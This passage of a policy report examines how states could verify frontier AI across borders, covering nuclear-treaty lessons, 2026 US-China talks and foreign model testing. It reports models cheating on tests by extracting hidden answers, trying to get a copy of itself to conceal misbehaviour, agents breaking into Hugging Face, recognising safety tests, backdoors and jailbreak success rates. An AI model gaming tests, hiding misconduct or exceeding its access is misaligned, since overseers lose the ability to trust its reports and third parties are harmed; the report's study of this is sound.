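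This gap matters because a model can cause harm before anyone sells it, and it can harm a company in C even if nobody there can buy it. The Commission sent its August requests after incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and etailment mentions the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

California's law deals with this case more directly because it applies even without a sale. Large frontier developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, so California learns what the company thinks of its own model. The rule is easiest to enforce against companies based in California, including several leading developers, and in those cases the state is acting as the home authority.

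C has no such advantage over a developer that builds its model in B, uses it in A and sells nothing abroad. If C wants to know what that model can do, it has to ask the governments of A and B.

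## The view that rival states must agree on inspections

The governments of A and B are unlikely to answer C if they regard it as a rival. Suppose A and C both have frontier developers, and each government fears what the other could do with its models. C cannot threaten to shut A's developer out of C's market if the model belongs to A's army, or if the developer never planned to sell there. C also cannot rely on A's regulator, which works for the government C distrusts. On this view, C can get access only by offering A the same access in return, under an agreement between the two governments.

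A fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. As a rough illustration, suppose country C gains 10 points if it and country A both hold back, loses 30 if it holds back alone, and gains nothing if it races ahead, whatever A does. C should then hold back only if it thinks A is more than 75 percent likely to do the same. A promise from A might leave C 50 percent confident, while inspections could raise its confidence above 75 percent. A would make the same calculation about C.

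The most ambitious proposals would limit AI development itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the US and China to lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties do not trust each other. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the development of automated AI research. Dong makes a Chinese version of the argument in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre. Dong wants records of which model ran and what it did that outsiders can check without relying on the developer's word.

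The agreement on Chinese auditors is a partial counterexample, since the threat of delisting gave American inspectors access to Chinese firms' files without a similar American concession. The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted to stay on the New York exchanges. Washington has no similar leverage when a Chinese company keeps a model to itself or gives it away.

Some analysts doubt that the United States needs a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the United States might keep its lead even if it regulated alone. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of falling behind, but it would no longer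 hold if China caught up, and it does not help an American official find out whether a particular Chinese model is safe.

### What inspectors did under nuclear treaties

Rival states have more experience inspecting each other's nuclear weapons programmes than any other kind of weapons programme. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three kinds of agreement.

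Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, almost every state without nuclear weapons promised never to make them. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then visit those places, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance.

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed treaties limiting the missiles and warheads they had ready for use. Under the early treaties, each country relied on satellites and presumably spies to count the other's weapons. Under later ones, they also exchanged lists of the number, type and location of their weapons and sent inspectors to check the lists.

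Bans on nuclear tests needed fewer visits because a network of about 300 sensor stations can pick up the waves and airborne particles from an explosion, and analysts work out where they came from.

These arrangements took a long time to build. The first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. The two countries first agreed to inspect each other's missile sites in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and later extended inspections to long-range missiles. The IAEA's inspectors started with research reactors and moved on to all the nuclear facilities in a country. Baker found that each of the strongest systems had replaced a weaker one.

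The worst failures involved secret sites, which the IAEA's original system repeatedly missed because it concentrated on facilities that governments had declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, approved in 1997, that makes it much easier to investigate suspicious sites. The protocol came almost thirty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty and binds only states that accept it.

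Baker reports no known major failure by the strongest system of each kind, and says that these systems detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. That record leaves out any violations that nobody found, and it contains too few attempts to show how the systems would perform against many.

Detecting a violation also does not make a state comply. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

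Governments accepted inspections partly because the inspectors' tasks were narrow. Most of the work at missile bases was simple measurement. Under the later treaties, for example, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, a number the host had already declared, while covers hid the warheads' design. The United States and the Soviet Union did tell each other some sensitive facts, however, including where their nuclear weapon bases were.

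The INF Treaty also offers a precedent for a country in B's position. The United States had missiles in Britain, Italy, Belgium and West Germany and had planned to put more in the Netherlands, but it could not invite Soviet inspectors into those countries without their consent. The five governments therefore signed a separate agreement to admit them. If A's developer rents chips in B, an agreement between A and C would likewise need B's consent.

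### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Baker limits the comparison to training large models on thousands of specialised chips, which are roughly equivalent to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on these materials because obtaining them is the hardest step in making a weapon, while designing the bomb is relatively simple. Frontier training also depends on a scarce physical input, and the chips are concentrated in large buildings that inspectors can visit. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections that states already accept, or less, provided that ordinary consumer chips could not be used to get round the rules.

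Chips are harder to track than plutonium in one respect, because they emit no radiation. An inspector who confirms that a chip exists also may not know what it computed. Baker therefore thinks an agreement would need new methods for checking what the chips computed without exposing the user's data and software.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest once training is over. A country that has made one bomb needs more plutonium to make a second, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them in hours. Inspectors who watched every large data centre could discover a new training run, but they could easily miss a copy of a finished model on a disk. An agreement on training would therefore do little to control models that already exist.

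AI also changes much faster than nuclear weapons technology. The IAEA has for decades used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for one weapon. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, so the ten thousand chips that need 29 days now would need little more than three. A treaty that took fifteen years to negotiate, or even five, would start with the wrong threshold unless the parties had agreed on a way to lower it.

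Protecting commercial secrets is a further difficulty, though nuclear inspectors have dealt with private companies too. A rival can learn very little about warhead design from a count of warheads, but a full job log might reveal how a developer divided its computing between experiments, which would be useful to a competitor.

Baker also warned in 2023 that governments would probably not accept inspections for AI as costly as those for nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. This could change quickly after a serious accident, and it would then be easier to reach an agreement if some inspections were already under way. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments can expand, much as the IAEA did with research reactors.

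### Which agreements could governments check?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest study of this question. It distinguishes checks that a state can make alone, such as satellite photographs and spying, from cooperative checks, in which the inspected state tries to prove that it has kept to the agreement. Checks made alone can reveal a new data centre or power station, but they give no reliable detail about what the chips compute. Verifying rules about computing therefore requires the inspected state's cooperation.

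The researchers rated six examples of agreements, first as things stood in 2025 and then after five years of serious work:

| Agreement | Could states verify it in 2025? | After five years of work? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
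| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limits in the first two rows arise because the sender cannot control what the recipient does next. If A gives C a method for testing whether a model can attack power grids, C can confirm that the method works, but A cannot be sure that C will use it only for defence.

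The fifth row contains the agreement that would settle the dispute over the invented developer's declaration. Harack and colleagues think states could verify such an agreement within a few years if they built special-purpose monitoring devices, installed them in data centres and set up a data centre that both sides had checked. This is a judgment about equipment that nobody has yet used on this scale, but it is more persuasive because the researchers assumed unfavourable conditions. They supposed that developers could spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss, that better algorithms would quickly reduce the computing needed, that armies and spy agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover that work too.

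Weapons remain difficult to verify under the same assumptions. A drone runs its model on an onboard computer, which an army will not let a rival examine. Even a perfect inspection before a battle would not show what software the drone ran during it.

Harack and colleagues also identify an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims". The hypothetical developer, for example, can use its log to prove that the declared run took place, but not to rule out a second run on other chips.

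Inspectors need more complete records to rule out a small hidden training run than a large one. A country with a million chips like those in the invented case would have 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million of these, or 0.08 percent, so inspectors who had accounted for 99 percent of the chip-hours would still have missed enough for twelve such runs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take nearly 8 percent, so the same inspectors could rule it out. Two rivals could therefore check a ban on enormous training runs with incomplete records, but the same records would be useless for policing the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP across a whole country.

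### Three approaches in a joint paper

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between countries and ask how governments could turn general goals for AI into claims that someone can check. "Our models are safe" is too vague for an inspector, who could at least try to confirm a claim such as "We trained no model above 10^26 FLOP this year".

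They regard oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. The invented case shows why a government might want more than one. With oversight, inspectors from C could visit the data centre in B, read the job log and question the engineers. The inspectors could notice things nobody had thought to record, but they would need visas and would see the developer's secrets.

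The developer could reduce both problems by giving C a mathematical proof that a recorded run used 8 × 10^24 FLOP, without handing over the record. Dong writes that cryptography can already show an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. But a sound proof about one run would not rule out a second run on other chips.

Infrastructure could help close that gap if devices in the data centre measured the work of all its chips. C would then have to trust the devices, and it would still need to know that there was no other data centre. The UN Scientific Advisory Board includes whistleblower protection in its list of methods, which could help because an employee may know about a site the government has not declared.

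Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are much more mature than others, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and companies. They also want the two countries to develop the methods in a way both can trust. Otherwise a Chinese data centre would have to install an American device that its owners suspected of spying, or the reverse.

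### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments talked about AI more in 2026 than in any earlier year, but they agreed on much less than the headlines implied.

In May, President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. In the China Daily report *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, Zhu (2026) says they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no statement of its own.

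Xi visited Washington in September, and on the 26th both governments said they had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue will cover the technology's risks and benefits, according to Stan (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

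If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick message through such a channel might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. But Beijing would have to take the message on trust, because it would have the right to be told about the incident but not to investigate it.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account was less specific. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep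 AI under human control. Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed a narrower principle in Lima in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Shenzhen understanding would be extremely hard to verify. A government that sees a missile launched cannot tell whether an officer considered the decision for an hour or simply followed a computer's recommendation. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments also have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

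Other items were only subjects for discussion. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two sides would work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA (2026). Sharing a test would help each side understand the other's results, but it would not let either run it on the other's unreleased models. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi had not gone into definitions.

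None of the announced agreements includes verification. They give neither country's officials the right to enter the other's data centres, read their logs or test the other's models before release. Even the incident channel was not yet operating when the presidents met in Shenzhen. In December, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, a Free Press Journal article relaying a South China Morning Post report, described the status of both the channel and the dialogue as unclear. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said the governments should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents they must report.

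The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Washington can impose such limits without Beijing's agreement, but they may make an agreement harder to reach, since a Chinese company that secretly rented chips to get round them would have a strong reason to keep American inspectors away.

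If the presidents agreed on inspections, they would need people able to carry them out. Asia Society's analysts think that neither government has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. The American testing institute has more experience evaluating them than any other part of the government, but it cannot control their release and depends on voluntary arrangements with developers. The Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024, but only for nuclear risks. China has several ministries with an interest in AI and a network of technical bodies, but no evaluator with clear powers over frontier models.

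The analysts expect at least a year or two of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures, rather than a single arms-control treaty. They note that the two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff led the American side without the support of a permanent technical body, and the talks did not continue under the next administration.

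## What a foreign authority can learn by testing the model itself

C does not need an agreement with A or B to test a model that it can download or buy access to. American and British government testers have examined several Chinese models this way since 2025. If C could answer every question about the model's safety with its own tests, it would not need the developer's transcripts from A or have to send anyone to check them.

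### Levels of access

Outside testers usually have only black-box access, so they can send the model questions and read its answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares this to doing biology without a microscope. With grey-box access, testers also see some of the model's internals, such as the activity of its artificial neurons while it produces an answer. White-box access gives them everything, including the weights. The paper also describes an arrangement in which testers can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights, which should appeal to developers worried about theft.

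In practice a foreign authority will probably have one of five kinds of access:

| Access | What C's testers can do | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Public API | See how the model treats an ordinary customer and how easily people get round its safeguards | Whether a model that refuses a task could have done it |
| API with safeguards off | Measure what the model can do when nothing blocks it | Whether the developer's server is running the version it claims |
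| Downloaded weights | Run any test in private, retrain the model and study its internals | How the developer trained the model, or what filters its own service adds |
| Internal access | Read the model's hidden reasoning and see the company's reports of incidents | What the developer chose not to hand over |
| Evaluators embedded in the company | Watch training and internal use, and question staff | Anything the company keeps from its own staff or from them |

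Suppose C's testers ask a model to write 100 programs that break into computers. It refuses 95 times through the public API, but writes 60 working programs with the safeguards off. The first result describes the risk from ordinary customers, and the second describes the risk if someone steals the weights or gets around the safeguards. C needs both figures, but it can get the second only if the developer cooperates or publishes the weights.

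Access to the weights also allows tests that no API supports. Tlaie and Farrell mention comparing a model's safety before and after further training. This matters for open-weight models because any user can retrain them, which often stops them from refusing harmful requests. Testers can also look for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, by measuring how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The European Commission can demand weights and internal access under Article 92 of the AI Act, but a smaller country may have to accept whatever access the developer offers.

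### What American and British testers found

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

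The differences in security were larger, and testers could measure them without an inspector in China. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

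CAISI continued the series in November 2025, when it judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips, tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI produced that figure by combining results from tests of very different difficulty, with a method that examiners use for students. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to the results and put them on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's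 odds of solving a given task should be about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The company may have reported those results accurately, since CAISI reproduced its score on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions. V4 Pro got 90 percent on that test and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 got 91. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and kept private, V4 Pro got 44 percent and Opus 4.6 got 60. The gap may be wider on PortBench because developers train on material that resembles public tests, or because V4 Pro is worse at the skills PortBench tests. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked tests on which V4 Pro did badly.

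CAISI's results are foreign evidence to a regulator outside the United States. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models while CAISI shows a widening one. The American commerce secretary welcomed the 2025 evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". Other governments therefore have a reason to ask for the transcripts or repeat some of the tests, although none of this shows that the measurements are wrong.

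UK AISI tested V4 Pro too, along with GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which it published in July 2026, covers only hacking. The testers used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network. An attack on the network takes 32 steps, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like leading closed models released four months earlier, and on the network it performed like one released almost seven months earlier. The lag in 2025 had been six to ten months.

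On the short tasks, V4 Pro was five months behind. It did worse on the network, where it scored below a model that was released seven months earlier and was not a leader in hacking even at that time. The British testers had not tried hard to get the best performance out of the Chinese models, and thought their results probably underestimated those models slightly. Their estimate of five months is compatible with CAISI's estimate of eight, because CAISI also tested mathematics, science and abstract reasoning. A claim that a model is "eight months behind" therefore means little unless it specifies the tests.

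UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a few days before the company was due to publish the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers ran the closed American models with their safeguards off, which they could do only because the developers allowed it. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

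### Why a score needs its set-up

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the model must learn to play without instructions. Each score came from a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can remember between moves.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the difference between two test harnesses. ARC Prize, which runs the test, has a standard harness that works with any company's model and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". This was higher than its best score on the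 standard harness, which it achieved at its maximum reasoning effort.

OpenAI had already seen this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported the gain in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But many people still compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

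Both of Astra's scores are accurate. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the other shows more of what Astra can do in a product built for it. If C's rule concerns dangerous abilities, C should generally use the set-up that gets the most out of the model, because a criminal would do the same. A developer that reported only 62.7 percent on a hacking test would be giving an accurate but less relevant figure.

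The scoring rule can change the result even when the model and harness stay the same. The nonprofit METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others it exploited bugs to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

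METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate rose to 71 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted those attempts as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the longest tasks.

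METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on the general trend in AI progress and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore relied partly on the developer's evidence, even though the test was meant to provide independent evidence. C would be in the same position unless it had other tests of its own.

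If the developer gives C only a score, C cannot tell which of these choices produced it. With the harness, the scoring rules and the transcripts, C's staff could rescore the attempts themselves and see how much the score changes.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Developers keep training a model after they have named it. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. The institute noted that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what the best models can do. A result for "Mythos Preview" is therefore incomplete unless it identifies the version.

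Hashes, short strings computed from a model's file, are a partial answer. If the model is open-weight, C can publish the hash of the weights it tested, and anyone who downloads the model later can check their copy against it without trusting the developer.

For a closed model, C sees only the answers that come back from a server in B. The developer can send C the correct hash while the server runs something else. To rule this out, C would need evidence from the server itself about which file it had loaded.

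A hash can also change completely when the model's behavior barely changes, for example if the developer stores the same weights in a more compact number format to save money. However, the hash stays the same if the developer removes a filter, rewrites the standing instructions or connects the model to new tools, any of which could make the model more dangerous. The developer could list hashes for those parts too, but C would have the same difficulty confirming that the server was using them.

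C can also compare behaviour by putting the same few thousand questions to the tested model and the one on sale, then checking whether they succeed and refuse at similar rates. Comparing individual answers would not be enough, because a model's wording is usually partly random and the same version can answer a question in two ways. This method should reveal a large change but could easily miss one that affects only rare requests. The developer might also recognise C's questions and route them to the tested model, so C should send them from ordinary customer accounts.

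### Models that recognise a test

Even the right version of a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it can recognise the test, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness". This matters most for safety evaluations that look for bad behaviour, because the model may behave well only during the test.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions. The rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the trained model also reasoned more often about whether it was being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

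In June 2026 Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, published results for Chinese models on an Anthropic test that places a model in a fictional scenario where something threatens its goals or continued operation. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (recognizing that they are being tested) to nearly the American level in a few months. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored almost 80 percent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 percent and GLM 5.1 scored 39 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

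The two accounts define the score differently. The Next Web describes it as the share of cases in which a model recognised the test and adjusted its answer, while Chow mentions only recognition. The difference matters because a model can recognise that a story is artificial without changing its answer.

If a model can recognise tests, the results could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations, but recognises 60 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave 4 percent of the time. If it recognised 95 percent of tests, they would see 0.5 percent. C could correct for this if it knew the recognition rate, but the model's written output may understate that rate, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

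Access to hidden reasoning helps somewhat. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and saw that the model thought a good deal about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught such obvious misconduct, because this suggested that the company would notice anything worse. If the next model appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that the model had learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR thought that testing before release could not determine whether it had without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

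### When the testers find nothing

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If C's staff watch a model break into a simulated network, they do not have to rely on the developer's claims about whether it can. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the testers may have used the wrong tests or stopped too early.

Part of the problem is chance. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target in any of the joint assessment's 41 exploit tasks. If we treat these as 41 independent attempts at similar tasks, a model with a true success rate of 7 percent would still fail them all about one time in twenty. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true chance of success is 10 percent per attempt, another team making ten attempts would have about a 35 percent chance of seeing no successes.

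More attempts would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty about whether the testers chose the right tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what a regulator must assume before treating a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. The testers must have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. The test tasks must be necessary steps towards that harm, so that a model that fails them could not cause it by another route. The testers must also have drawn out the model's full ability, which may require further training, better tools or more attempts.

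Barnett and Thiergart think a regulator might be able to justify these assumptions about human misuse, because testers only have to match what criminals could do and can have better access than the criminals. They do not see how a regulator could justify the assumptions for a model that acts on its own, since it might deliberately fail the test or find a method that no human had considered. They would require developers to list their assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and would halt development if the defence were inadequate. C could require the list and the defence without the halt, and its staff could at least use the list to decide which tests to try next.

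Backdoors are an extreme case of behaviour that testing can miss. In a November 2026 joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that the models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Suppose a model writes insecure code only when a request contains a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are about 1.25 × 10^14 such sequences, so a tester who tried ten a second would need roughly 400,000 years to try them all. Access to the weights allows a more targeted search, but finding no backdoor would still be weak evidence that there isn't one. A Chinese regulator testing an American model would face the same problem.

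### Evaluators inside the company

Some harm also happens before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model.

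Apollo's proposed remedy is to give outside evaluators the access of an employee. In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), their job is to confirm or refute specific safety claims that the developer has made. A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims a developer should be able to support about whether its models try to subvert it:

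- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests found no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- the company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred

C could check the second claim by testing the finished model, within the limits already described. It would need the training records and the logs of internal use to check the first and third. The fourth depends on the company's monitoring as well as the model.

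Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, and METR will publish its results. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, partly because details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive, so it would rather let evaluators see the information and report their conclusions. Such access could also help C with the compute-use declaration. An evaluator in A might read the job log from B and confirm the 23 days without giving C the log, although the evaluator would see only the records the company had.

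Embedded evaluators also avoid part of the border problem, because a private evaluator in A needs the company's invitation but not the consent of A's government. However, this means the company chooses its own inspector. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

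There is also a dispute about what evaluators may publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but lets evaluators disclose that it made major redactions. C should ask about such terms. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

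OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Before relying on an embedded evaluator's report, C should therefore check what the evaluator could see, because "embedded" may not mean employee-level access.

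### Could outsiders reproduce a safety evaluation?

A blind replication would help show how much C can learn without the developer's records. Suppose a developer in A completes a safety evaluation and deposits the result with a third party. An institute in C and one in another country, D, then test the same version of the model, confirmed by its hash. Neither institute knows the developer's result or the other's. They first work from the written description of the test, then repeat it with the developer's harness and scoring rules.

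If both institutes match the developer's result in the first round, C can rely on its own tests for that kind of claim. If they match it only in the second round, C should insist on receiving the full set-up. If their results still differ from the developer's, the developer's result depends on something they could not reproduce, and C has good reason to ask for the original transcripts and question the people who ran the test.

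The test must be large enough to separate real differences from chance. If the developer reports that its model complied with 2 percent of 1,000 dangerous requests and an institute measures 5 percent on a new sample of the same size, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With only 100 requests in each sample, chance could quite plausibly explain it.

Agreement could still mean that everyone had missed the same problem. To check for this, the developer could supply a second version of the model, deliberately trained to have a weakness, without telling the institutes which version was which. If neither institute found the weakness, their agreement about the normal version would be much less reassuring.

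The cross-border tests so far do not meet this standard. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on science questions, but it already knew the score and the test did not concern safety. The British and American institutes used different tasks when they tested V4 Pro, and they tested Kimi K3 as a single team. The international network's joint exercises were mainly meant to improve methods. An open-weight model would be the easiest to start with, because the institutes could run it themselves and the developer would only have to keep its results sealed until they had finished.

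## What can be known of a training run from outside the country

C could not learn from any of these tests how long the chips in B ran. The declaration of 8 × 10^24 FLOP concerns a past event in a building that C cannot enter. C can still estimate the size of the run from published figures and compare the estimate with physical evidence, such as electricity use and chip shipments. If these methods were accurate enough, C could check the declaration without B's help.

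### Two estimates of the same run

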